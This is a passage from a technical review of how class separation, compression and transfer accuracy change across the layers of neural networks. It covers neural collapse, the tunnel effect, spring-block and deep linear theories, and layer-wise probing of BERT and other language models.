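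Within-class variability fell through the shallower layers and then leveled off, except on CIFAR-100, where training did not noticeably reduce it. The angles between class means kept moving toward the symmetric arrangement through the last layer. On easy datasets such as MNIST, the nearest-center rule agreed with the finished network on every training image from a shallow layer, but on CIFAR-100 it did so only in the final layers.

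The plateau conflicts with a constant reduction at every layer. The formula can't explain the conflict, because Parker and colleagues measured variability with $D$ divided by the number of classes. But their training differed from He and Su's. They minimized squared error instead of cross-entropy, used fully connected layers with 4,096 units instead of 100, and did not pick learning rates to make the curve straight.

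Something similar happens in networks that predict numbers. Rangamani and Unal (2026), in *Deep Neural Regression Collapse*, trained fully connected and residual networks on tasks such as estimating age from a photograph. These tasks have no classes, so they replaced within-class variability with the share of variance outside the layer's top $t$ directions, where $t$ is the number of values to predict. In several layers below the output, this share became small and a linear readout predicted the targets about as well as the whole network. Their experiments indicate that weight decay is necessary for this collapse.

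### Networks that separate unevenly

In *Spring-block theory of feature learning in deep neural networks*, Shi, Pan and Dokmanić (2025) produced curves of several shapes, including a flattening one, by changing how they trained a network. They call it puzzling that "just as many networks do not abide by" the equal-separation law. "Just as many" is an informal remark rather than a count, but their experiments do show that the law is easy to break.

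They measured separation with the logarithm of the trace ratio, where He and Su used $D$. Their standard network had seven hidden layers of 100 units, and they trained it on 2,560 MNIST images. They then varied two things:

- **Nonlinearity.** They used the activation function $\max(\alpha z, z)$. At $\alpha = 1$ it leaves every number unchanged, so the network is linear, and at $\alpha = 0$ it is the ReLU.
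- **Noise.** They added randomness in four ways: by corrupting labels and inputs, raising the learning rate, increasing dropout, or training on smaller batches.

All four kinds of noise gave the same diagram. With strong nonlinearity and little noise, the separation curve fell slowly at first and steeply at the end, so the deep layers did most of the separating. Weak nonlinearity and strong noise shifted most of the separation to the shallow layers, and the curve fell steeply before flattening. Between these extremes, where the two influences balanced, the curve was close to straight.

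Test accuracy tended to be highest where the curve was straightest. One series of single runs shows the pattern:

| Learning rate | Where most separation happens | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | Deep layers | 91.93% |
| 0.001 | Evenly across layers | 92.52% |
| 0.01 | Shallow layers | 89.99% |

The first two scores are too close to distinguish reliably from single runs. The main diagrams are stronger evidence because they average ten runs per setting and agree across the four kinds of noise. Shi and colleagues also added dropout to a convolutional network whose deep layers were producing most of the class separation. Dropout of 5% straightened the separation curve and raised test accuracy, while 30% bent the curve the other way and lowered accuracy.

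Separating classes evenly across layers may not be what causes good test performance. A moderate amount of dropout often reduces overfitting, and it could straighten the curve as a side effect. There was also an exception when Shi and colleagues varied the learning rate on CIFAR-10, where the best networks did slightly more of the separation in their deep layers. For now, a straight curve is a plausible sign of well-chosen training settings and is worth checking alongside validation accuracy.

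Very deep networks can depart from the law in another way. In a 20-layer network, separation stalled and got slightly worse between layers 14 and 18. Shi and colleagues removed the layers after the 13th and added a new linear output layer. The shortened network scored 89.6% on test images, and 90.1% after they retrained all of it.

### A chain of springs and blocks

To explain the diagram, Shi and colleagues compare the network to a row of $L$ blocks on a rough table, joined by springs of stiffness $k$. The first spring is attached to a wall and the last to a point at distance $y$. The extension $d_\ell$ of spring $\ell$ represents the separation that layer $\ell$ adds. Friction represents nonlinearity, and random shaking represents noise in training.

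Without friction or shaking, all springs stretch equally, as in He and Su's law. Friction changes this. Block $\ell$ slides to the right until the pull of the next spring exceeds the pull of the previous one by exactly the friction $\mu_\rightarrow$, and then it stops:

$$k(d_{\ell+1} - d_\ell) = \mu_\rightarrow.$$

Each spring therefore ends up longer than the one before it by $\mu_\rightarrow/k$. Adding up the extensions gives the resting position of each block,

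$$x_\ell^* = \frac{y\,\ell}{L+1} - \frac{\mu_\rightarrow}{2k}\,\ell\,(L+1-\ell).$$

With three blocks, a total length of 40 and $\mu_\rightarrow/k = 2$, the four springs stretch by 7, 9, 11 and 13. The last spring represents the deepest layer, so in this model that layer contributes the most to class separation.

Shaking the chain lets blocks slip in both directions, so friction against leftward movement, $\mu_\leftarrow$, begins to matter. Under strong shaking, the effective friction approaches $(\mu_\rightarrow - \mu_\leftarrow)/2$. If $\mu_\leftarrow$ equals $\mu_\rightarrow$, the springs even out at 10 each. If $\mu_\leftarrow/k$ is 6, each spring extends by 2 less than the one before it, giving extensions of 13, 11, 9 and 7. As shaking increases from zero, the extensions in this last chain go from uneven to even, then become uneven in the opposite direction. The trained networks change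 in the same way as noise increases.

The model needs $\mu_\leftarrow$ to be larger than $\mu_\rightarrow$ to reproduce the whole diagram. Shi and colleagues justify this by saying that noise accumulates as activations pass from shallow to deep layers, so the deepest layers receive the noisiest training signals. The analogy is reasonable, but they did not derive it from a network's equations, and they chose the friction and noise values to make the model's curves resemble the measured ones. The link to test accuracy is even weaker. Identical springs store the least elastic energy for a given total length when they are stretched equally, so Shi and colleagues checked whether networks that separate classes evenly across layers also perform best.

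Rangamani and Unal object that this approach leaves out the tendency of trained networks' weights and representations to occupy only a few directions, which they consider crucial to explaining why networks perform well on new data. The objection is fair, because a spring's extension is a single number and can't represent directions.

### Geometric decay in deep linear networks

A deep linear network has no activation functions, so each layer only multiplies its input by a matrix. The whole network is equivalent to a single matrix and cannot make inseparable classes separable. It can still shrink the spread within classes layer by layer. Its equations are also simple enough for proofs.

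Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Deep Representation Learning via Layerwise Feature Compression and Discrimination*, proved that the trace ratio falls geometrically in such a network under certain assumptions. The reason is easiest to see if the training inputs are orthonormal, meaning that each has length 1 and any two are perpendicular:

1. The network must send all $n$ inputs of a class to the same label vector. To do so, it stretches the directions of the class means by a total factor of $\sqrt n$.
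2. If the $L$ layers share this work equally, each stretches those directions by $n^{1/(2L)}$.
3. Each layer multiplies the remaining directions, which contain the spread within classes, by a small number $\varepsilon$.
4. Variance grows with the square of length, so each layer multiplies the trace ratio by about $\varepsilon^2/n^{1/L}$.

With 100 inputs per class, six layers and $\varepsilon = 0.3$, the factor is 0.042, a 24-fold drop per layer. The theorem allows small departures from orthonormality and gives upper and lower bounds on the factor.

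The result assumes equally large classes and inputs with at least as many dimensions as there are training examples. The trained weights must be the smallest that fit the labels exactly, be almost equally balanced across layers, and multiply most of the other directions by nearly the same $\varepsilon$. Wang and colleagues' proof that training produces such weights covers only exactly orthonormal inputs, with as many examples as dimensions. It also requires training to start from suitably scaled orthogonal matrices, take infinitesimally small steps, and reach a global optimum.

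Yaras, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *The Law of Parsimony in Gradient Descent for Learning Deep Linear Networks*, show where $\varepsilon$ comes from. They assume a similar starting point and inputs with equal variance in every direction. Under these assumptions, gradient descent changes each hidden layer's matrix only within a subspace with twice as many dimensions as there are classes, so 20 dimensions for ten classes, however wide the layer is. Every other direction keeps its initial scale unless weight decay shrinks it. In this theory, the spread within classes shrinks relative to the class means because training amplifies the class directions but not most others. Starting with smaller weights makes this shrinkage faster.

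Wang and colleagues also describe the angles between class means as widening at a linear rate. They prove a lower bound on 1 minus the largest cosine between class means, which measures the smallest angle, and this bound rises linearly with depth. The measure itself could stay above the bound without rising linearly.

Gawade, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *A Closed Form Depth-Width Law for Neural Collapse in Deep Linear Networks*, derived the rate of decay in October 2026 without assuming anything about the trained weights. They start from a theory of the most probable inner products between representations, given the data and a random distribution over possible weights. They assume that the input inner products are exchangeable, so that swapping two examples of a class, or two whole classes, changes nothing. The trace ratio $R_l$ then falls by the same factor at every layer. When the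 width $N$ is large and the assumed noise in the labels is small, the total reduction over $L$ layers depends on depth and width only through $\tau = L/N$:

$$\frac{R_L}{R_0} \to \exp\left[-W_0\!\left(\mu\tau e^{K\tau}\right)\right].$$

Here $W_0(z)$ is the number $w$ for which $we^w = z$, and $K$ is the number of classes. The constant $\mu$ is the number of examples per class divided by the strength of the class signal in the input, after rescaling for the assumed size of the weights. With five classes and $\mu = 50$, either 16 layers of 256 units or 32 layers of 512 units would reduce the ratio to 29% of its input value. Widening a network without adding layers weakens the compression.

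Networks trained with a noisy form of gradient descent on four artificial classes followed the predicted factor after a slower start in the first layers. For nonlinear networks, Gawade and colleagues solved an approximate version of the theory, and the trained networks collapsed more strongly in deeper layers than this version predicted. They name the assumption of exchangeability as their main limitation, because real samples do not satisfy it and it makes the class means perfectly symmetric from the start.

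Neither theorem directly explains He and Su's law, because both concern the trace ratio rather than $D$. Under their idealized assumptions, $D$ is already 0 at the input. If the inputs are exactly orthonormal, each input's deviation from its class mean is perpendicular to all the class means, and $D$ measures only the spread along directions in which the means differ. The same is true of exchangeable inputs. Shi and colleagues found a related problem in experiments with linear networks, where $D$ did not show the differences between layers that the trace ratio did. For ReLU networks on MNIST, the two measures gave similar curves.

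The linear theory may still describe part of what ordinary networks do. Wang and colleagues trained two networks on CIFAR-10, one with eight ReLU layers and one with three ReLU layers followed by five linear ones. The linear layers compressed the classes in much the same way as the ReLU layers they replaced. After the first three layers, a linear probe could already separate the training images almost perfectly, which left mostly compression for the later layers.

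### Rectifiers move the means, thresholds shrink the spread

Classes are not yet linearly separable in the earlier layers, so a theory of those layers must include nonlinearity. *Separation and Concentration in Deep Networks* (Zarka, Guth and Mallat, 2020) describes how a rectifier (ReLU) can move class means apart and a soft threshold can shrink the spread around them.

Suppose two classes have Gaussian values along some direction, both with mean 0 but with standard deviations of 1 and 3. Because the means are equal, no linear classifier can separate the classes well along this direction. For a Gaussian variable $z$ with mean 0, the average of $\max(z, 0)$ is the standard deviation divided by $\sqrt{2\pi}$. A ReLU therefore turns the difference in spread into a difference in means, which become about 0.4 and 1.2.

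A single ReLU also discards the negative values. Zarka and colleagues avoid this by pairing every unit with one that has opposite weights. Since $\mathrm{ReLU}(z) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-z) = z$, a linear readout can recover the original input, so the best linear classifier on the new representation is at least as good as the best one on the input. They prove that the Fisher ratio, which compares between-class with within-class scatter, also can't fall. They don't establish how much either will improve.

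The soft threshold moves every number toward zero by $\lambda$, and sets it to zero if it was closer than that:

$$\rho_t(z) = \mathrm{sign}(z)\,\max(|z| - \lambda, 0).$$

If a class mean has a few large coordinates and the variation within the class consists of many small ones, thresholding removes most of the variation and barely moves the mean. The formal result assumes that each class is a mixture of Gaussians in $d$ dimensions, all with standard deviation $\sigma$ in every coordinate, and that their means have few large coordinates in a suitable basis. With a threshold of $\lambda = \sigma\sqrt{2\ln d}$, the variance within each Gaussian falls from $\sigma^2 d$ to a quantity that grows only logarithmically with $d$, but differences between the means of Gaussians in the same class remain. Zarka and colleagues say that these bounds explain rising Fisher ratios only qualitatively.

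They tested both mechanisms in networks with one hidden layer and learned weights. The table includes an absolute-value function. When a class is symmetric around zero, this function separates means in the same way as a pair of opposite ReLUs.

| Operation before the linear classifier | MNIST error (%) | CIFAR-10 error (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None (pixels) | 7.4 | 60.5 |
| Absolute value | 1.3 | 28.1 |
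| Soft threshold | 1.4 | 34.8 |
| ReLU with a threshold | 1.3 | 26.5 |

On MNIST, all three nonlinearities worked about equally well. The digits are centered, so the average images of the classes already differ, and reducing the spread within each class is enough. In CIFAR-10, objects can appear anywhere in the picture, so the average images of different classes look much alike. The soft threshold did worse there, as the theory would suggest, because it preserves differences between means and there is little difference to preserve. The ReLU with a threshold did best, probably because it can both reduce the spread and separate the means.

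Zarka and colleagues then built a deep network that uses fixed wavelet filters with rectifiers to separate the class means, and learned layers with soft thresholds to reduce the spread within each class. The network matched ResNet-18's accuracy on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet with fewer layers, which shows that these two mechanisms are enough to build a good classifier. The result doesn't show whether ordinary networks also use separate layers for the two mechanisms, and the theory doesn't require each layer to contribute equally.

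### Whether collapse in many layers is optimal

Other theoretical work identifies the final arrangement of representations that has the lowest loss, without following the layer-by-layer process. It mainly uses the unconstrained features model, which treats the representations at some layer as numbers that training can set freely, as if the layers below could produce any values. In the original version, only the final classifier follows that layer, and neural collapse is the best solution under the usual losses. The deep version places several layers after the free representations, so researchers can use it to study collapse below the last hidden layer.

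The first result for the deep version came from *Deep Neural Collapse Is Provably Optimal for the Deep Unconstrained Features Model* (2023), in which Súkeník, Mondelli and Lampert showed that collapse in all these layers is optimal for two classes. A year later, the same researchers considered more than two classes in *Neural collapse vs. low-rank bias*. According to the summary in Wu and Mondelli's *Neural Collapse beyond the Unconstrained Features Model* (2025), every optimum in that case still has variability collapse, but the symmetric class means and their alignment with the weights are no longer optimal.

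The reason is that penalizing the weights of many layers in a row favors low-rank solutions. A symmetric arrangement of $K$ class means needs $K-1$ independent directions at each layer, and the penalty favors using fewer, even if the means become less symmetric. Two classes need only one direction, which may be why the conflict doesn't arise for them. Rangamani and Unal still describe the question as open for more than two classes and for regression with several targets. According to Wu and Mondelli, though, only the symmetry is in doubt, and the shrinking spread within classes is optimal whether or not the means are symmetric.

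An optimum of this model may also differ from what training reaches. The model ignores the input data, so it can't relate collapse to test error, and its representations don't evolve like those of a real network. Wu and Mondelli therefore studied a three-layer network that computes its representations from the data. They proved that any state with small loss and a nearly zero gradient is close to variability collapse, and that training by gradient flow (gradient descent with infinitesimally small steps) reaches such states. For some well-separated kinds of data, test error also vanishes. The proof requires an infinitely wide first layer, a linear last layer, random noise in training and a smooth, bounded activation function, which rules out the ReLU. It covers only the representations just before the linear layer and doesn't show how collapse builds up over many layers.

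## Layers after the classes are already separable, and transfer to new data

In many image classifiers, a linear probe comes close to the network's final accuracy well before the last layer. In *The Tunnel Effect*, Masarczyk, Ostaszewski and colleagues (2023) divide such networks into two parts. The early layers, which they call the extractor, make the classes linearly separable. The remaining layers, the tunnel, add little accuracy and mainly compress the representations.

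### Where the tunnel starts

The tunnel starts at the first layer whose probe reaches 95% of the network's final accuracy. For a network that ends at 90%, the probe must reach 85.5%. Masarczyk and colleagues also tried a threshold of 98%. One of their datasets, CINIC-10, combines CIFAR-10 with downsized ImageNet photographs of the same ten classes.

| Network | Training data | Start at 95% | Start at 98% |
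|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, 13 layers | CIFAR-10 | 4 | 5 |
| VGG-19 | CIFAR-10 | 7 | 7 |
| VGG-19 | CIFAR-100 | 8 | 8 |
| VGG-19 | CINIC-10 | 7 | 7 |
| ResNet-34 | CIFAR-10 | 20 | 29 |
| ResNet-34 | CIFAR-100 | 29 | 30 |
| ResNet-34 | CINIC-10 | 17 | 17 |

The boundary is sharp in VGG-19, but in ResNet-34 on CIFAR-10 the stricter threshold moves it by nine layers because probe accuracy was still rising slowly.

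The representations keep changing inside the tunnel. In VGG-19 on CIFAR-10, the numerical rank (here the number of directions with at least a thousandth of the largest variance) fell to about the number of classes. Examples moved closer to their class means, and the class means moved apart. The pattern was less regular in ResNet-34, where the rank was higher and spiked at layer 29.

Depth had the clearest effect on the length of the tunnel. Masarczyk and colleagues trained fully connected networks of several depths on CIFAR-10, and the tunnel started at layer 4 in all of them, so every extra layer made it longer. Width had less effect. Cutting the number of channels to a quarter delayed the start of the tunnel by one layer in VGG-19 and two in ResNet-18, while doubling the number didn't change the start in either network. ResNet-34 showed no trend with width.

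They also conclude that tasks with fewer classes produce longer tunnels, though within one dataset the effect was usually small. Training VGG-19 on 30 of the CIFAR-100 classes instead of all 100 moved the tunnel's start only from layer 9 to layer 8 in that set of runs. The exception was ResNet-34 on CINIC-10, where the tunnel started at layer 17 with ten classes and at layer 9 with three or five. They found no effect of the number of training images, since VGG-19 has the same tunnel on CIFAR-10 and the much larger CINIC-10. In ResNet-34, however, the tunnel started at different layers on the two datasets.

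### Saturated probes and continuing separation

A flat probe curve is compatible with He and Su's law of equal separation, in which every layer reduces the separation fuzziness $D$ by the same factor. $D$ measures how tightly the classes cluster, so it can keep falling after the probe stops making errors and its accuracy can no longer rise.

For example, take two Gaussian classes of equal size with the same variance in every direction. The best linear boundary lies midway between their means and classifies a fraction $\Phi(1/\sqrt D)$ of the points correctly, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Suppose $D$ is 4 at the input and each layer halves it.

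| Layer | $D$ | Best linear accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 69.1 |
| 1 | 2 | 76.0 |
| 2 | 1 | 84.1 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 92.1 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 97.7 |
| 5 | 0.125 | 99.8 |
| 6 | 0.0625 | 99.997 |

By the 95% criterion, this network has a tunnel that starts at layer 4, although every layer reduces $D$ equally. Adding six more layers of the same kind would lengthen the tunnel without moving its start, as in the fully connected networks. An early plateau in probe accuracy is therefore weak evidence that a network has two kinds of layers. The drop in rank and the transfer results below are better evidence.

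$D$ may not fall at a constant rate inside a tunnel. The shrinking clusters in VGG-19 are consistent with a constant rate, but Parker and colleagues found networks in which within-class variability leveled off in the deeper layers. Other measures can also reveal changes that don't show up in a saturated probe's accuracy, as Doimo found with density clustering in ResNet-152.

### Resetting, swapping and removing the later layers

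Masarczyk and colleagues tested whether the tunnel layers are idle. In VGG-19 on CIFAR-10, the weights of these layers changed much less during training than those of the extractor. When they reset the tunnel weights to their initial values and left the extractor unchanged, performance "deteriorated significantly", so the network depended on those small changes. The researchers don't give a figure for the drop.

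The final classifier had adapted to the trained tunnel's output, and resetting the tunnel to untrained weights changes the arrangement of points the classifier receives. The reset therefore doesn't show that the task needs so many layers. When Masarczyk and colleagues trained shorter versions of VGG-19 from scratch, accuracy stayed about the same until the network became shorter than the original extractor.

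They also swapped tunnels between tasks. They trained VGG-19 on five CIFAR-10 classes and then on the other five, and saved the extractor and the tunnel after each task. The first extractor scored 92.0% on the first task with its own tunnel and 92.5% with the tunnel from the second task. This suggests that the tunnel's compression is not specific to particular classes.

That result did not hold in a harder test. Harun, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *What Variables Affect Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Pretrained Models?*, trained ResNet-18 on 50 ImageNet classes and then on 50 others. Replacing the first tunnel with the second lowered accuracy on the first task from 64.0% to 37.6% with 32 × 32 pixel images, and from 74.4% to 54.3% with 224 × 224 pixel images. In these networks, the tunnel was specific to the classes it was trained on. The architecture, images and number of classes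 all differed from the first experiment, so it isn't clear which difference explains the disagreement.

### Transfer to new classes

The tunnel barely affects accuracy on the classes the network was trained on, but it can hurt accuracy on others. Masarczyk and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10, froze them, and fitted linear probes at every layer to classify images from ten CIFAR-100 classes, none of which appear in CIFAR-10. Probe accuracy usually peaked at the last layer before the tunnel and then declined, roughly in step with the rank.

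The decline began around layer 7 of VGG-19 for every other dataset they tried, including flowers, pets, food and house numbers. It was mildest for STL-10, which shares nine of its ten classes with CIFAR-10 but takes its images from ImageNet. They also reversed the experiment, training on parts of CIFAR-100 and probing for CIFAR-10 classes. The decline started earlier when there were fewer training classes.

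Compression causes this loss because a direction that is useless for the training classes may be the one that separates the new classes. Suppose a network learns to tell cats from trucks, and an early layer has one coordinate for cat versus truck and another for spotted versus striped. Keeping the second coordinate does not reduce the training loss, and drawing all cats together removes it. A probe then has little information left for telling leopards from tigers.

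How much information is permanently lost depends on how the layers compress. If a ReLU sets the spotted–striped coordinate to zero for every image, no probe can recover it. If ten layers each halve it, it shrinks about 1,000-fold, but a linear probe can still use it with weights 1,000 times as large. A probe trained for a fixed number of passes through the data, such as the 30 that Masarczyk and colleagues used, may not reach weights that large. Some of the measured decline may therefore be due to the probe's limited training.

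The two-task experiment shows the same loss within CIFAR-10. After VGG-19 had been trained on the second five classes, a linear classifier fitted directly to the extractor's output still identified the first five with 74.4% accuracy. Retraining the classifier on top of the tunnel gave only 56.1%.

### What strengthens or weakens the effect

The original experiments all used images of 32 × 32 pixels and at most 100 classes. Harun and colleagues tested a much wider range of conditions. They trained 64 networks from the VGG, ResNet and vision transformer families, 52 of them on a 100-class subset of ImageNet and the rest on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100. They then fitted 8,604 linear probes, covering each network's own task and eight new datasets per network. For each new dataset, they computed the share of transfer accuracy that survives to the end of the network:

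$$r = 100 \times \frac{\text{probe accuracy at the last hidden layer}}{\text{probe accuracy at the best layer}}.$$

A value of 100 means there is no tunnel. Of the 64 networks, 39 retained an average of less than 80% across the new datasets (a "strong" tunnel), and four retained at least 95% (a "negligible" one). The table gives average results from paired comparisons.

| Change | Retained before (%) | Retained after (%) |
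|---|---|---|
| Train on CIFAR-100 instead of CIFAR-10 | 35.8 | 73.4 |
| Add random crops and flips to the training images | 64.3 | 78.4 |
| Remove the first two pooling steps from a VGG network | 64.9 | 84.4 |
| Deepen a VGG network from 11 to 17 layers | 89.2 | 69.4 |
| Replace VGG-11 with ResNet-34, which has more parameters per image | 87.2 | 62.8 |

The last comparison changes the architecture and the depth as well as the number of parameters, so it can't isolate the effect of size. In a statistical model fitted to all the results, the number of training classes had the largest role and size only a minor one. Harun and colleagues confirmed the effect of classes with a more controlled experiment. They kept the total at 10,000 training images and found that spreading them over 100 classes instead of 10 greatly weakened the tunnel. Adding images per class had a relatively small effect.

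Image resolution has a less consistent effect. Harun and colleagues report that higher resolution weakens the tunnel. In ResNet-18 trained without random crops and flips, it raised the retained share from 41% to 81%, but in a small vision transformer trained the same way, it lowered the share from 95% to 64%. With crops and flips, the transformer retained more than 90% at either resolution.

A network can also keep a high share of its best accuracy and still transfer poorly. The low-resolution transformer kept 95% but averaged only 32% on the new datasets, while the high-resolution ResNet-18 kept 81% and averaged 40%.

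Their results also count against using the 95% criterion to choose a layer for transfer. In a 17-layer VGG network trained on small images, the probe for the original task reached 95% of final accuracy at layer 14, but accuracy on new datasets had been declining since layer 9. Fitting probes for the new task and comparing layers on validation data is therefore a better way to choose.

### Small initial scores lead to stronger compression

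Masarczyk, Ostaszewski and colleagues (2025), in *Unpacking Softmax*, later found that the softmax temperature used in training controls the effect. The classifier divides its scores by the temperature $T$ before the softmax, so a higher temperature makes the class probabilities more equal. With a high temperature, or with weights that produce small scores, an untrained network gives every class almost the same probability for every image. To fit the labels, it has to make its scores much larger.

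Networks did this by lining up a few directions across many layers, so that each layer stretched the output of the previous one. Small differences in stretching then compound. Over ten layers, a direction stretched 1.5-fold per layer is stretched 58-fold in total, while one stretched 1.1-fold per layer is stretched 2.6-fold. A few directions therefore come to dominate, and the rank falls.

The table compares ordinary training with training that starts from small scores. "Depth used" is the position of the first layer whose probe reaches 99% of the last layer's accuracy, as a fraction of the network's depth. "Transfer loss" is the relative drop in new-data accuracy from the best layer to the last.

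| Network | Training data | Depth used, ordinary / small scores (%) | Transfer loss, ordinary / small scores (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34 | CIFAR-100 | 100 / 68 | 16 / 51 |
| ResNet-34 | 100 ImageNet classes | 100 / 85 | 6 / 52 |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 100 / 78 | 5 / 22 |
| VGG-19 | CIFAR-10 | 47 / 53 | 64 / 64 |

VGG-19 has smaller scores than the ResNets even in ordinary training, which probably explains why its tunnel is so long and why reducing the scores further makes little difference. The ordinary ResNets have almost no tunnel by this strict criterion, and on ImageNet they lose only about 5% on new data.

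One benefit of compression is that it makes images from outside the training classes easier to detect. For ResNet-34 trained on CIFAR-100, small initial scores raised the AUROC for detecting CIFAR-10 images from 0.62 to 0.76.

### Self-supervised and very large models

Most large pretrained models show little of the effect. Harun and colleagues probed eight public models trained on ImageNet, five of them with self-supervised methods, which learn from images without class labels. Six of the eight retained at least 95% of their best transfer accuracy. The exceptions were two versions of ResNet-50. The self-supervised version retained 86%, and the supervised version retained 82% overall but only 37% on a dataset of aircraft types. Harun and colleagues therefore revised the hypothesis, proposing that the extractor grows with the diversity of the training data and can take up the entire network.

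Later studies found that the last layer is still often not the best one for unfamiliar data. In *Intermediate Layer Classifiers for OOD generalization*, Uselis and Oh (2025) found that the second-to-last hidden layer consistently did better than the last one when the test data differed from the training data. The best layer varied between datasets.

*Layer by layer, module by module* (Odonnat, Feofanov and colleagues, March 2026) probed every layer of a vision transformer with 86 million parameters, before and after fine-tuning it on the target dataset. Before fine-tuning, probes on the late layers became less accurate as the target data moved further from the pretraining data. After fine-tuning, probes on the last layers were the most accurate. This is good evidence that the decline comes from a mismatch between the pretraining and target data rather than a fixed property of late layers.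 However, the paper had no direct measure of the mismatch. It ranked datasets by how well the fine-tuned model did on them, which also reflects how hard each dataset is.

In November, a larger study, *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues, 2026), tested 15 vision models with 22 million to 7 billion parameters on 18 datasets. It compared the final output with the best position anywhere in the network, including positions inside a layer. Among the 307-million-parameter models, the best position beat the final output by an average of 4.4 percentage points in a supervised transformer and 1.7 points in DINOv3, a self-supervised model from a family pretrained on far more images. Model size had no significant effect on the gain across the 15 models.

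Depth accounts for only part of these gains, since choosing the best layer but still reading its ordinary output recovered 32% of the gain on average. The gains are also somewhat overstated because the researchers picked the best position by its test accuracy. They were larger on harder datasets, with a rank correlation of 0.87, but a model that already scores 99% has almost no room to improve. A test with corrupted images partly avoids this problem. The researchers trained probes on clean CIFAR-10 images and tested them on increasingly blurred or noisy ones, and the best layer moved earlier as the corruption got worse.

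Linear probe accuracy can also level off before the last layers in self-supervised models. *Growing to See* (2026) covers vision transformers that gain layers during training. In a large one, accuracy leveled off around the middle of the network, and several curves dipped slightly before the end. The last layers may be specializing in the pretraining task. They can't be compressing toward labeled classes, because pretraining used no labels. The shape of the curve also depended on training length. One way of adding layers gave a broad advantage in the middle of the network after 50,000 training steps, but most of it was gone after 500,000.

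## What layer-wise measurements find in language models

Training shapes an image classifier's last layer to separate a single list of classes. A language model has no such list, so the analyst chooses what to look for, such as grammar, topic or the answer to a sum, and each choice gives a different curve over the same layers. The model produces a separate representation for every token, so the results also depend on the choice of readout. The last layer serves the pretraining task, which in GPT-type models is to predict the next token. Information that doesn't help with that task can fade by the last layer, even if it was easy to read in the middle layers.

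### BERT and the classical pipeline

Older language software usually worked as a pipeline. One program labeled parts of speech, the next worked out the grammar, and later ones found names, identified who did what to whom (semantic roles) and linked words such as "she" to the person they refer to (coreference). *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline* (Tenney, Das and Pavlick, 2019) reported that the layers of BERT follow roughly the same order.

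"BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline" (2019) froze BERT and trained probes on eight labeling tasks. Each probe received only the vectors of the words it had to label, so any information about the rest of the sentence had to come from BERT. The paper then used two measurements to find which layers mattered for each task. The first was the weight a trained probe gave each layer, and the second was how much scores improved when probes could also use the next layer up.

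The first lets a probe use all layers at once. For each token $i$, it receives the weighted sum

$$h_i = \gamma \sum_{\ell=0}^{L} s_\ell\, h_i^{(\ell)},$$

where the weights $s_\ell$ are positive and add up to 1. Training sets these weights and the scale $\gamma$ together with the probe. The *center of gravity*, $\sum_\ell \ell s_\ell$, is the average layer that the probe draws on. In BERT-large, which has 24 layers, equal weights on the input vectors and every layer give a center of gravity of 12. A value near 12 can therefore mean that a task has no particular location.

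The second way adds layers one at a time. One probe uses layer 0 alone, the next uses layers 0 and 1, and so on. If $\Delta_\ell$ is the improvement in score from adding layer $\ell$, the *expected layer* is

$$\frac{\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \ell\,\Delta_\ell}{\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \Delta_\ell}.$$

Suppose adding layer 1 raises the score from 80 to 86, adding layer 2 raises it to 88, and adding layer 10 raises it to 90. The expected layer is (1 × 6 + 2 × 2 + 10 × 2)/10 = 3, although some examples needed layer 10.

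Parts of speech came first by both measures, followed by phrases, grammatical dependencies, semantic roles and coreference. The 12-layer version of BERT gave the same general order. But the two measures pointed to different layers. In BERT-large, the largest improvements came in layers 1–7, while the mixing weights were concentrated in layers 9–20. Tenney and colleagues think shallow cues are enough to guess many labels early. In one of their datasets, 89% of part-of-speech tags were already correct at layer 0, where the vectors contain no context. The expected layer excludes examples solved at layer 0, but those solved at layer 1 or 2 still lower it, so it partly measures how much context a typical example needs.

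Relations between nouns and finer-grained properties of semantic roles had no clear location, since their mixing weights were close to uniform. Individual sentences could also depart from the average order. In "he smoked toronto in the playoffs", the probes first labeled "toronto" as a place. They relabeled it as an organization, the sports team, only after the semantic-role probe had identified it as the thing being "smoked".

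In *Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?*, Niu, Lu and Penn (2022) re-examined this work and a related study by Jawahar and colleagues. They concluded that the pipeline-like separation "lacks conclusive empirical support". Their probe, GridLoc, also takes into account token positions, training rounds and random seeds. Using it, they found regularities stronger than those of layer depth, and they suggest that depth may not be the best way to explain how BERT works.

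The averages are still reasonable evidence that a probe can read grammatical labels from earlier layers of BERT than coreference, but much weaker evidence that BERT works in stages, with each stage using the output of the one before. A task with many easy examples would have an early average layer even if BERT handled all the tasks in parallel.

### Middle layers compared with the last layer

Many applications use a language model as a text encoder, training a classifier on its last-layer representation as a summary of the text. *Layer by Layer* (Skean, Arefin and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the last layer is the right choice by scoring every layer of several models on 32 tasks from the Massive Text Embedding Benchmark (MTEB), including text classification and clustering. The models included BERT, Pythia (a GPT-type model) and Mamba, which uses a recurrent mechanism instead of attention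 (the operation that moves information between positions in a transformer).

In nearly every task, some intermediate layer outperformed the last one. The average improvement ranged from 2% to 16%, and the best layer was often near the middle. The size of the improvement is more informative than how often it occurred, because if 24 layers were equally good and differed only by noise, some other layer would still score higher than the last one 23 times out of 24.

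Skean and colleagues propose that middle layers strike a balance, keeping useful information while discarding low-level detail. They measured this with three kinds of statistics:

- **Entropy.** Compute the inner products between all pairs of vectors, take the eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ of the resulting table, and set $p_i = \lambda_i/\sum_j \lambda_j$. The entropy is $S = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$. *Prompt entropy* applies this to the tokens of one text. It is low if their vectors vary along only a few directions.
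- **Curvature.** Draw an arrow from each token's vector to the next one's and average the angle between successive arrows. A straight path has a curvature of 0°. Independent random points in a high-dimensional space give about 120°.
- **Invariance.** Make two altered copies of each text, for example by swapping characters, and check whether the copies stay closer to each other than to other texts.

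The exponential of this entropy, $e^S$, is the effective rank computed from squared singular values. Skean and colleagues state that effective rank is a lower bound on $e^S$, but the version computed from unsquared values is an upper bound.

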